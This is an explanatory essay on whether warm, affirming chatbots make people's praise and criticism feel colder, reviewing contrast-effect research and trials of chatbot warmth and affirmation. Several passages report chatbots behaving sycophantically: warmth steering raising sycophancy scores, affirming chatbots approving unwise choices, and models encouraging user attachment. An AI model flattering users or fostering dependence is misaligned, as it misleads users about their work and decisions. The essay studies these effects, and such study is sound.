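Voichek and Novemsky attribute this to attention. Someone with a $100 parking ticket looks at the fine on the next car, while someone who wins $100 on a scratch card doesn't much care what others won. When the researchers asked people to think about the comparison while rating a gain, the difference between gains and losses disappeared. It also disappeared when people rated a loss first, and so already had the comparison in mind when they rated a gain.

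The colleague's remark contains both kinds of outcome, since "good" is mild praise and "fix section two" is mild criticism. The user can compare them with a chatbot's grander praise and gentler criticism, perhaps "one small thing you might consider". If her reactions work like the gamblers', "good" should please her almost as much as before, but "fix section two" should sting noticeably more. A chatbot might therefore make people seem harsher more than it makes their kindness seem flat, and this would happen mostly when her work has faults.

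Word order could also matter. In "fix section two, but the rest is good", the criticism comes first and may remind her of how the chatbot would have phrased it, so that "good" also seems worse by comparison. The word "good" on its own would be least affected.

None of these experiments involved remarks from other people. In several of them, people judged a loss against a larger or smaller loss, and those results apply to criticism only if the chatbot criticises the user. If it never does, the user could compare "fix section two" only with its praise. Voichek and Novemsky also cite evidence that contrast is stronger when differences are easy to put into numbers. The gap between $5 and 40 cents is much easier to quantify than the gap between "brilliant" and "good", so contrast effects on praise and criticism may be smaller than those in the experiments.

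### When slights become rare

A chatbot that is almost never rude could also change what its users count as rude. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots gradually became rare for some participants, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them about the change or offered them money to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, people counted a narrower range of shades as blue.

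The same thing happened with more complex judgements. Participants started to see threat in faces they had previously judged harmless as threatening faces became rare, and they rejected research proposals they would earlier have allowed as unethical ones became rare. Range-frequency theory can explain this, because an ambiguous face ranks higher among the remaining faces once the most threatening ones are gone.

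Slights could plausibly behave like this. Suppose a tenth of the remarks a user hears from people are slights, and she then starts getting three polite chatbot replies for every remark from a person. Slights now make up 2.5% of everything she hears. If her idea of a slight widened to compensate, she might begin to count a friend's "ok." or a colleague's "fix section two" as one, and so feel slighted more often even though nobody had become ruder.

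But Levari and colleagues' participants saw a single series of dots or faces, and a user may not treat her chatbot's replies and her friends' remarks as one series. If she considers only what people say, slights are as common as ever, and she has no reason to start counting milder remarks as slights. That could change if the chatbot also replaced her more difficult conversations, for example if she took her complaints to it instead of to a blunt sister. Slights would then make up a smaller share of what people say to her, and she might grow more sensitive to them even if she never compared anyone with the chatbot.

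## Whether feelings change or only the words for them

After a lot of chatbot use, a user who once rated a friend's praise 6 out of 7 for warmth might rate it 4. The praise may please her less, or she may feel the same and just use the scale differently. Psychologists have argued about this ambiguity since the 1950s. For simple judgements, the best evidence suggests that context mostly changes how people use the scale rather than what they experience, though there are exceptions, one of which may matter for praise.

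### The large mouse and the small elephant

In 1958 S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who worked on measuring sensation, objected to Helson's adaptation-level theory. Helson thought that a weight really feels lighter after heavier ones, but Stevens thought that people were only adjusting their words, as we do when we talk about large mice and small elephants without any confusion about which is bigger. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, quote his later verdict that context effects "rate no better than a nuisance".

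In 1961 Krantz and Campbell tried to separate changes in how people perceive length from changes in how they use words like "long". They compared judgements of lines on a relative scale with estimates in inches. Because "long" depends on the other lines in the set and an inch does not, people who had changed only their use of words should still estimate accurately in inches. The estimates in inches also shifted, though less than the relative judgements, which suggests that context affected both perception and language.

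But asking for numbers doesn't remove the problem. Mellers and Birnbaum asked people how dark various dot patterns were compared with a standard pattern, which counted as 100. People gave much higher numbers when the instructions included 900 as an example than when the highest example was 300. The patterns were the same, so the examples had presumably changed people's idea of what a big number was.

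Stevens's objection works well against only some of the evidence for contrast. The card players who averaged 14 cents a round differed only in how they rated their satisfaction, so he could say that they had used the scale differently. He would have more trouble explaining the households that moved from expensive cities, because they differed in the rents they paid and not only in how they used the word "cheap".

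### Where context acts

Mellers and Birnbaum divide a judgement into steps. A thing produces an impression, and the person then turns the impression into an answer:

R = J(H(x))

H turns a thing, x, into an impression, and J turns that impression into a response, R. If the chatbot has changed H, the friend's praise now makes a different impression on the user. If it has changed only J, the praise makes the same impression but the user describes it differently, which is a label shift. A single rating can't show which of these has happened.

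In *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (1983), Mellers and Birnbaum had people judge two things together to test whether context changes feelings or only the words for them. They asked 160 undergraduates to rate the performance of imaginary students from 1 to 9, and most of the undergraduates used two exam scores per student. Forty of the imaginary students appeared in two classes, one where most of the others had low scores and one where most had high scores. The forty got higher ratings in the low-scoring class, as range-frequency theory predicts.

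Two scores per student help show which step the class affects. Suppose one student got 20 on both exams and another got 5 and 35, and that the class changes the impression each score makes. On a scale where 5 counts as 0 and 35 counts as 1, a 20 might count as 0.65 in the weak class, where it beats most scores. The steady student then totals 1.3 and the erratic one totals 1. In the strong class, a 20 might count as only 0.35, so the steady student totals 0.7 and ranks below the erratic one. But if the class affects only the final step, in which the overall impression becomes a rating, both students' ratings can rise or fall while their order stays the same.

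Mellers and Birnbaum estimated the impressions from the ratings and found that they were almost identical in the two classes. Range-frequency theory accurately described the last step, from impression to number. Their 1982 experiments gave the same result when people compared the darkness of two dot patterns. This is a problem for the chatbot hypothesis because the formula that lowered the colleague's "good, but fix section two" from 0.75 to 0.38 may describe only how the user would fill in a questionnaire. She might not mind the remark any more than before.

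But the raters had no stake in the imaginary students, and a score of 20 is the same number in any class. A colleague's remark concerns the user's own work and has no fixed value.

The result also changed when people compared different kinds of things. In another of the 1982 experiments, participants judged the difference between the darkness of a dot pattern and the size of a circle. This time the other dot patterns did change the impressions that went into the comparison. Mellers found something similar when people judged whether academics' salaries were fair given their merit. Their judgments depended on where a salary stood among the other salaries and where the person's merit stood among the other merits.

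The user makes both kinds of comparison. Asking "Is this warmer than what the chatbot wrote?" means comparing praise with praise, as the raters compared dots with dots. Asking "Does he appreciate how much work I put into this?" means comparing praise with effort, which is more like comparing salary with merit. If a chatbot changes more than the user's labels, it seems likely to affect whether the user feels underappreciated. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments involved praise.

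Asking herself how she feels won't necessarily tell the user whether her feelings have changed or only her words for them. In *Context effects in retrospective judgments of personal experiences*, Robinson (1981) had people recall events from their lives and rate how strongly the events had affected them. Questionnaires that brought highly emotional experiences to mind shifted these ratings, in a direction that depended on how energised the person was at the time. The questionnaires didn't change people's estimates of how long ago the events had happened. Participants' confidence ratings suggested that they hadn't noticed any influence.

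### What "excellent" tells the user

A change in labels alone would still matter, because people get information from them. The information in a message is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability of getting that message, and one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. The word "excellent" carries about 3.3 bits if a reader applies it to 10% of drafts, but about 0.15 bits if the reader applies it to 90%.

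To tell people much about their drafts, the word "excellent" has to be rare and also go to better work more often than to worse work. A chatbot that called a random tenth of drafts "excellent" would surprise people by 3.3 bits each time but tell them nothing about their drafts.

Suppose the user writes 100 drafts, of which 20 are strong. Her colleague calls ten drafts "excellent", nine of them strong and one weak. The chatbot calls 90 drafts "excellent", including all 20 strong ones.

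| | Share of drafts that are strong, if called "excellent" | If not called "excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 90% | 12% |
| Chatbot | 22% | 0% |

Before she hears any feedback, a draft has a 20% chance of being strong. That chance rises to 90% if the colleague calls it "excellent", but only to 22% if the chatbot does. She learns the most from the chatbot when it leaves the word out, because all ten of those drafts are weak. These numbers are invented, but the SyPr results also showed chatbot praise rising far less steeply than merit.

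A label shift can therefore cause real disappointment. A mere "good" from the chatbot suggests that a draft is weak, but the colleague says "good" about most drafts, including more than half of the strong ones. If the user reads his "good" as she would read the chatbot's, she will conclude that he thinks her draft is weak and be disappointed, even though the same degree of approval pleases her as much as it ever did. He could correct her mistake by telling her how much he approves. If she instead needed more approval than before to be pleased, his explanation wouldn't help much.

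### Stars and adverbs

Something like this has happened to online ratings. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. The share of workers receiving a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85% in six years. By the formula above, the information in a perfect rating fell from 1.6 bits to 0.23, while the information in any lower rating rose from about 0.6 bits to 2.7.

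To check whether the workers had simply improved, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but much less so than the stars, and the researchers attribute over half of the rise in scores to lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If the comments had become inflated too, lower standards would account for an even larger share of the rise.

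Employers seem to have given higher scores because they were reluctant to harm workers, rather than because they had got used to high scores. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. The platform later began showing future employers averages of the private scores, in batches that usually hid who had given each score. Private scores started to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments changed little. As low scores become rarer, each one does a worker more damage, so employers become even less willing to give one.

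Feedback among colleagues could inflate in the same way. If people at an office start using chatbots to write their comments and "excellent" becomes standard, "good" will begin to look like a complaint, and considerate colleagues will avoid it. This could happen without anyone's feelings about praise changing. It would also make people sound more like chatbots, which would remove some of the contrast that the hypothesis depends on.

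Words of emphasis lose their force over much longer periods. In *From insanely jealous to insanely delicious*, Luo, Jurafsky and Levin (2019) tracked 250 adverbs such as "terribly" and "insanely" in English fiction from 1850 to the 1990s, along with 178 other adverbs such as "quickly". They compared adverbs by the words that appeared near them. Over time, the first group came to resemble "very" faster than the second did. In 1850 "terribly" appeared with words like "deformed" and "fatal", but by 1990 it also appeared with "small" and "pregnant". Luo and colleagues think the change begins in phrases such as "insanely jealous". Jealousy is already a little mad, so a reader can take "insanely" to mean "very", and later writers can use it in phrases such as "insanely delicious".

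They measured the loss of a word's original meaning, which can happen without a loss of force. "Insanely delicious" has nothing to do with madness but is still emphatic. But the linguist Dwight Bolinger, whom they quote, thought that for many speakers "all means of emphasis quickly become stale and need to be replaced". *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) summarises research that found that intensifiers appear, spread and then decline as newer ones take over.

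An experiment on prices suggests why common words might be weaker. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, asked 30 people to guess the price of laptops, watches and coffee makers described as, for example, "very expensive" or "phenomenally expensive". They estimated that an adverb ten times as rare raised the guess by about 13%, and an extra syllable raised it by about 9%. They suggest that listeners expect a speaker who takes the trouble to use an unusual word to mean something extreme.

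By this reasoning, "brilliant" should weaken for a user who reads it every day. However, Bennett and Goodman compared different words at one time, not one word as it became more common, and rarity and length explained only a small part of the variation in guesses. A more direct sign would be people adding intensifiers to a word more often. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) proposes that this means the word alone has become less intense. If chatbots are weakening "good", their users might increasingly write "really good" where they used to write "good".

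### What people read into inflated praise

A single intensifier can also affect what people do. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) had 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a Van Gogh painting at a Dutch science museum. Each child then got a note attributed to a made-up professional painter. Some notes read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", others left out "incredibly", and the rest contained no comment on the drawing. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of figures, each with an easy figure and a hard one that would teach them more.

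On average, the three groups chose about the same number of hard figures. But compared with plain praise, "incredibly" led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer hard figures and children with high self-esteem to choose more. The decrease was statistically significant only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average in self-esteem, which would be about one child in ten if self-esteem followed a bell curve.

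Brummelman and colleagues think that inflated praise sets a standard the child feels she has to keep meeting. They didn't measure this, but they tested two other explanations. The children didn't find the inflated note less sincere, and they didn't take it as a sign that the painter thought they had little talent. If their explanation is right and also applies to adults, a user whose chatbot calls her drafts brilliant might become more reluctant to show her colleague the next one, whatever she thinks of his tone.

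People inflate their praise too. When Brummelman and colleagues asked 712 adults, mostly parents, to write praise for imaginary children, a quarter of the praise was inflated. Inflated praise was more common for children with low self-esteem (33%) than for those with high self-esteem (18%), so adults gave it most to the kind of child it discouraged in the museum study. In a second study, researchers filmed parents giving their own children maths exercises at home, and again a quarter of the praise was inflated.

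The German psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer studied situations in which two pupils do equally well on an easy test and the teacher praises only one of them. Many adults conclude that the teacher thinks the praised pupil is *less* able. Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, explain that people probably assume that teachers praise effort and that a pupil who needs a lot of effort to pass an easy test can't be very able, or that the teacher expected less of that pupil. In the usual version, both pupils also fail a hard test and the teacher blames only the one she didn't praise, which suggests that she expected more of him. Across several experiments, an average of 64% of participants drew this kind of conclusion, though the share varied a lot, and children under nine don't seem to draw it.

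People probably wouldn't draw the same conclusion from a chatbot's praise. Kaspar and Stelz report that the effect requires the person giving the praise to know the recipient's ability, and it concerns recipients who are treated differently from someone who did just as well. A chatbot reading a stranger's draft doesn't know her ability, and it praises almost everybody, so she is more likely to conclude that it says that to everyone than that it thinks she is slow.

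The colleague does know her ability. If he says only "good" about a report he would have praised lavishly had a trainee written it, she may infer that he expects good work from her. Meyer's effect could therefore make plain praise from people who know her more flattering, which is the opposite of what contrast predicts.

There is no direct evidence on how far adults discount a chatbot's praise for their work. In their research review, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Henderlong and Lepper concluded that praise can help motivation if it seems sincere, so a user who thinks the chatbot flatters everyone should be less motivated by its praise. But people don't dismiss everything a chatbot tells them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an approving chatbot left people more convinced that they had been right than a disapproving one did, though they may have been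 persuaded by its arguments rather than by a compliment.

A colleague's praise keeps its effect only if the user discounts the chatbot's praise alone. Someone who learns that a chatbot's "brilliant" means "fine" can still take her colleague's "brilliant" at face value, much as people learn that one friend exaggerates and another doesn't. But if she decides that "brilliant" is just something people say, she will discount it from her colleague too, and he will need a stronger word to please her as much as before.

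## How users get used to a warm chatbot

Most of the laboratory experiments on neutral points were too short to show whether weeks of warmth would shift them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. About 2,000 people talked every weekday for four weeks to a chatbot set at one of five levels of warmth, and after each conversation they rated how engaging it had been. At first they rated warm chatbots much more engaging than cool ones, but most of that difference later disappeared.

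### Warmth as a dose

A developer can make a chatbot warmer by instructing it to be friendly, but an instruction has no units and a user can talk the chatbot out of it. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which they used, turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer:

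new activity = old activity + λ × vector

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At zero, the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and act as if it were building a bond with the user. A negative λ makes it formal and detached.

To find the vector, the researchers collected nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking reply and one detached reply in each pair. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made detached replies more likely.

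In a separate study, 297 people judged the chatbot steadily more sociable, warm and humanlike as the steering strength (λ) rose, with little loss of coherence. Steering also kept the chatbot's manner stable when simulated users asked it to change, for example by saying "talk to me like we're close friends". Strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points.

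However, raising λ increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Ibrahim and colleagues separated the two by keeping the style constant and varying only affirmation. Here, participants may have been getting used to agreement as much as to warmth.

### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial began with 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each dose: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal topics and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it made little difference to most results. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and 1,820 people stayed until the end. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had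 one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

In the table, "warm" means the two positive doses and "cool" means the two negative ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cool, averaged over the month | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm fell 0.17 per session, cool rose 0.19 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the difference |
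| Mood after a conversation, allowing for mood before it | +2.5 | Warm fell 0.12 per session, cool showed no significant change |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 per week overall, faster at warmer doses |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 per week overall, faster at warmer doses |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change |

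After the first conversation, warm chatbots scored 11 points higher on engagement than cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cool chatbots more engaging over time.

Emotional topics lost their appeal in a similar way. At first, people who discussed them rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable than people who discussed politics did, but this gap shrank by 0.2 points per session and had almost closed by the end. Their helpfulness ratings also fell by 0.28 points per session relative to the political group's. The trend in helpfulness therefore depended on the topic, although it was similar for warm and cool chatbots.

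The drop in how understood participants felt is harder to interpret, because that feeling rose over three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The two trials used different chatbots and different questions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### How much warmth people like

At a dose of 0.5, people found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future. All three measures were lower at a dose of 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extravagant emotion from a machine puts people off. Parducci's participants likewise preferred a moderately friendly face to a very friendly one. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports a plateau instead of a peak. Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium made it seem more human, but raising it to maximal made no significant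 further difference.

If people prefer moderate warmth, the chatbots they choose will probably move their neutral point less than the most effusive ones would. The toned-down chatbot in the ten-remark example had this smaller effect.

Commercial chatbots have been moving towards the most appealing dose of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28.

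An average like this hides large differences between companies. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users who became increasingly attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. They scored eight newer models from 0 to 3 on how far they encouraged that attachment. Two Claude models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, two GPT-5 models about 0.4, and the Gemini and Grok models between 0.8 and 1.0. A second AI judge ranked the models almost identically but gave them much closer scores. The test measures how a chatbot responds to attachment, which isn't quite the same as how warm it is unprompted.

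The amount of warmth a user receives can also vary within a conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues found in *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) that models respond differently to equally personal messages depending on how much the user has confided earlier. The difference often lasts for several turns after they return to small talk.

### Did the neutral point move?

If people's neutral point moves towards whatever they keep hearing, a warm chatbot should gradually seem less warm and a cool one less cold. The ratings of engagingness fit this. Frederick and Loewenstein's formula for updating the adaptation level gives a rough speed. If the neutral point moves about 5% of the way towards the chatbot's tone in each session, the gap shrinks by 62% over 19 further sessions, and half of it disappears in about 14. This assumes that ratings depend only on distance from neutral and that nothing else participants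 heard that month had any influence.

Other explanations also predict some convergence. Boredom is the easiest to set aside, because it should have lowered everyone's ratings, but ratings of the cool chatbots rose. People also don't always tire of a supportive chatbot. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants used one at a steady rate for 14 days, and its average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

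Novelty is a better explanation, since a chatbot's jokes and confidences may be fun for a few days and then become tiresome. That would explain the decline of the warm chatbots, but not the rise of the cool ones. Perhaps people learned to get more out of the cool ones, but then they should also have found them more helpful over time relative to the warm ones, and they didn't.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people picked for extreme scores to score closer to average the next time, because luck contributed to the first score. The researchers compared groups of about 800 people, formed at random before anybody had rated anything, so luck can explain very little of the original 11 points. Regression would be a problem if they had instead picked out the participants who rated their chatbot very highly on the first day.

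First ratings can also be too high for no obvious reason, according to *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review of studies that ask people the same questions repeatedly. Later ratings should then fall in both groups, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no such bias with sliders like the ones in this trial.

A label shift is harder to rule out because each participant talked to only one chatbot. Participants with a cool chatbot may have started using "engaging" to mean "engaging for a conversation like this", and those with a warm one may have become stricter about using the word. Their ratings would then converge even if how the conversations felt had not changed.

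The stable helpfulness ratings do little to rule out this explanation, because warm and cool chatbots hardly differed in helpfulness, so there was little difference to shrink. The friend-or-tool ratings are more useful. They differed by 14.5 points, and that difference didn't shrink significantly between the first week and the last, so people weren't simply readjusting every slider to suit their own chatbot. But people first answered this question after five conversations, so any earlier adjustment wouldn't show up in the ratings.

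The mood ratings are the best evidence that participants' feelings changed. Participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood just before and just after each conversation. If they had only changed how they used the scale, both ratings should have moved together. Instead, the mood lift from a warm chatbot faded, which suggests that the conversations became less enjoyable. The lift from a cool chatbot didn't grow, so the rise in its engagingness ratings could still reflect a change in how participants used the scale. The trial therefore supports adaptation to warmth better than adaptation to coolness. This conclusion is tentative, because the two mood trends differed by only 0.08 points per session.

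### Habituation without a new neutral point

If the warm chatbots really did become less enjoyable, habituation could explain it without any change in people's sense of neutral. Repetition would weaken both their delight in warmth and their irritation at coldness.

Switching users to a moderately warm chatbot could help distinguish the two explanations. A user whose neutral point has risen should find it cold, but one who has merely grown tired of effusiveness might find it a relief. None of the participants switched chatbots. The people who complained that GPT-5 felt cold after GPT-4o did switch, and some companion users in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) felt that OpenAI had almost "silenced" their companions. But the new model differed from the old one in more than tone.

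Comparing doses could also help. According to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, habituation is usually slower and weaker when the stimulus is strong. Adaptation-level theory, by contrast, predicts that the warmest chatbot's ratings should fall the furthest, since they start furthest above neutral. The main analysis by Kirk and colleagues can't show which prediction is right, because they assumed that change over time was proportional to the dose.

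The weekends in the trial offer another check. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* explains that a habituated response recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while. If warm chatbots were more engaging on Mondays than on the Fridays before, that would mean two days off had undone some of the effect. Such a rebound would show how quickly the effect fades, which matters for whether a shift could reach the user's daily life. It wouldn't show which explanation was right, because a weekend of ordinary conversation could also pull a raised neutral point back down.

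### Liking less, wanting more

While the warm chatbots were losing their appeal, people became sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between the pleasure of a reward ("liking") and the motivation to pursue it ("wanting"). In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review evidence for their theory that separate brain processes produce the two. In some people, repeated drug use increases the wanting without increasing the liking.

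Several of the trial's results look like wanting. By the end, people with warm chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people with cool ones did. A single session had no such effect a month later. Participants could also spend a few extra unpaid minutes saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in the single-session study. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

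For 23% of participants, liking for the chatbot fell while sadness at parting from it rose. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency and estimate that warm chatbots produced one extra case for every 23 people. Their figures imply rates of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cool ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cool one too. Kirk and colleagues also counted any rise or fall, however small.

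Participants may have grown sadder simply because the conversations were ending for good. Each week, they rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and most of the rise came in the fourth and final week. A user can be sadder about losing something than about pausing it, even if she doesn't want it more than she did before. A raised neutral point could also make her sad at the end, because she would be losing something that had become normal, but that doesn't easily explain why sadness rose with cool chatbots too.

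These questions also measure something different from the "wanting" in the theory. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* points out that this wanting can be unconscious and need not involve a goal. Sadness at parting isn't enough to establish attachment, either. A review of 12 studies, described by Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists it as one of four marks, along with wanting to stay close, turning to the other for comfort, and using them as a secure base from which to explore. The reviewers concluded that the studies didn't show true attachment to AI.

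People's behavior after a trial ends may be more informative. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a survey had gone back to the chatbot at some point, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players who had gone back to the games. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who interacted more intensively with a social chatbot at the start were more likely to be using one later, but they had chosen to use it themselves. These results suggest that a few weeks with a chatbot don't create a strong habit in most people, though some users may be exceptions.

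### What participants did not judge

Participants rated their chatbot but never a message from a friend or colleague. The trial therefore provides evidence about how users get used to a chatbot, but it didn't test whether people seem colder by comparison. The user could tire of the chatbot's warmth and still enjoy her colleague's "good" as much as before.

Two results bear indirectly on people. Warmth made the chatbot seem more like a friend, which should make users more likely to compare it with their friends, though the average participant still saw it more as a tool. The researchers also combined measures of loneliness and social connectedness into a score for social health. After four weeks, people with warm chatbots scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with cool ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). If the warm chatbots had made human company disappointing enough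 to leave people lonelier, the score should have fallen. But users could find a friend's messages a little flatter without any change in the score. A project at the Oxford Internet Institute uses another long randomised trial to examine whether prolonged chatbot use changes how people see one another.

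## How people judge friends and family after a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about their friends and families as well as their chatbots. Their five experiments, with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations, are the most direct evidence that a chatbot can affect how its users feel about other people. After three weeks, people who used an affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral one. It is much less clear that they came to expect more of their friends.

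### What people want from friends

In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how much various kinds of support would matter if they talked it over with someone close to them, and others rated how much they would matter with an AI system. People wanted much more understanding and care (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI system. Practical advice mattered about equally.

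In the second experiment, 391 people discussed their situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot. They rated the affirming one higher for two things people mainly want from friends, understanding and care (d = 0.54) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73). They did not rate it higher for practical advice.

This makes the second link more plausible. Very good coffee spoiled ordinary coffee less for people who thought of the two as different drinks. Users might likewise see a chatbot that only looked things up as too different from a friend to compare. They have more reason to compare a friend with a chatbot that comforts and encourages them, though neither experiment checked whether anyone did.

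In the third experiment, participants predicted how a conversation with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had just used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were slightly larger when participants had a friend or relative in mind rather than a romantic partner.

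The second finding may help explain the first. Someone who has just explained her problem to a chatbot and heard that she is right may not feel like explaining it again to her sister. She may also suspect that her sister will take the other side, and so rightly expect that conversation to require more effort. Either way, she could still find her sister's reply as kind as she would have before.

### Three weeks of affirmation

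The three-week trial is more informative because participants continued their ordinary lives between conversations. The 1,364 participants matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot were asked to talk to it 12 times, choosing from 16 topics. The researchers built the topics around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy approval could do harm. About 84% of these participants completed every session, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots.

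| Outcome | Affirming compared with neutral chatbot (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Leaning towards the chatbot over close others for advice | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| How much better people understood them than the chatbot did | 0.25 lower | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | No |
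| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating themselves above the people they know | 0.11 higher | No |

The result on advice mostly reflects how participants saw the chatbot. They still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale if their chatbot was affirming. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that 59% of this difference came from feeling understood by the chatbot, 48% from finding the conversations helpful, and 34% from being in a good mood. (These add up to more than 100% because the three overlap.) All three are reasons to like the chatbot more, and they could produce the difference even if participants liked their friends as much as before.

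The difference in advice-seeking also appeared early and persisted throughout the three weeks. If the cause were a neutral point that rose a little with each conversation, the difference should have started small and grown. This pattern fits better with people quickly deciding that the affirming chatbot was good to talk to, although a neutral point that moved very fast could also produce it.

Participants felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. If they had grown used to its affirmation, as the hedonic treadmill predicts, this feeling should have faded. Their mood after conversations, though, stayed level or declined slightly.

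### Did the chatbot raise the bar?

The lower satisfaction is the finding closest to the colleague example. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that affirming AI "can raise the bar against which human relationships are judged". Participants felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points when it was neutral but only 0.13 when it was affirming. The main evidence for the suggestion is a mediation analysis in which this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The remaining drop was no longer statistically significant.

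"No longer significant" doesn't mean that nothing remained. About 0.11 of the original 0.19 points were left over, which is more than half.

The gap is also awkward to use in a mediation analysis because it is the difference between two feelings. The affirming chatbot narrowed it mainly by making people feel more understood by the chatbot. But the gap could predict satisfaction because people with understanding friends tend to have both a wide gap and a pleasant social life. An analysis that uses only the difference can therefore wrongly find that the chatbot affected satisfaction by narrowing the gap.

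Suppose that satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for every point by which someone's friends understand her better, and that the chatbot has no effect on satisfaction. If feelings about friends and feelings about the chatbot vary equally and independently, then each extra point of gap between them goes with 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 points of satisfaction. The affirming chatbot narrows the gap by 0.43 points, so the analysis would attribute a loss of 0.43 × 0.2, or about 0.09 points, to the narrower gap. It would also report an equal gain by other routes, since the total effect is zero. Ibrahim and colleagues reported a loss of 0.079 points.

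The 0.4 is invented, but the example shows that the mediation result could have been much the same even if nobody had compared a friend with a chatbot. It doesn't explain the drop in satisfaction itself, which was found by comparing randomly assigned groups.

A better test would compare people who feel equally understood by their friends and check whether those who feel more understood by their chatbot are less satisfied with their social lives. If the comparison hypothesis is right, they should be. Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the effect on its own, but this doesn't rule out a contrast effect, because people who find everybody understanding would score high on both measures and could hide it. The researchers have published their data, so others can run the test.

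A more direct check is how well participants felt understood by other people, which was one of the trial's main outcomes. If the affirming chatbot had raised their standard for understanding, they should have felt less understood by friends. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.23 to 0.07, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the drop in satisfaction.

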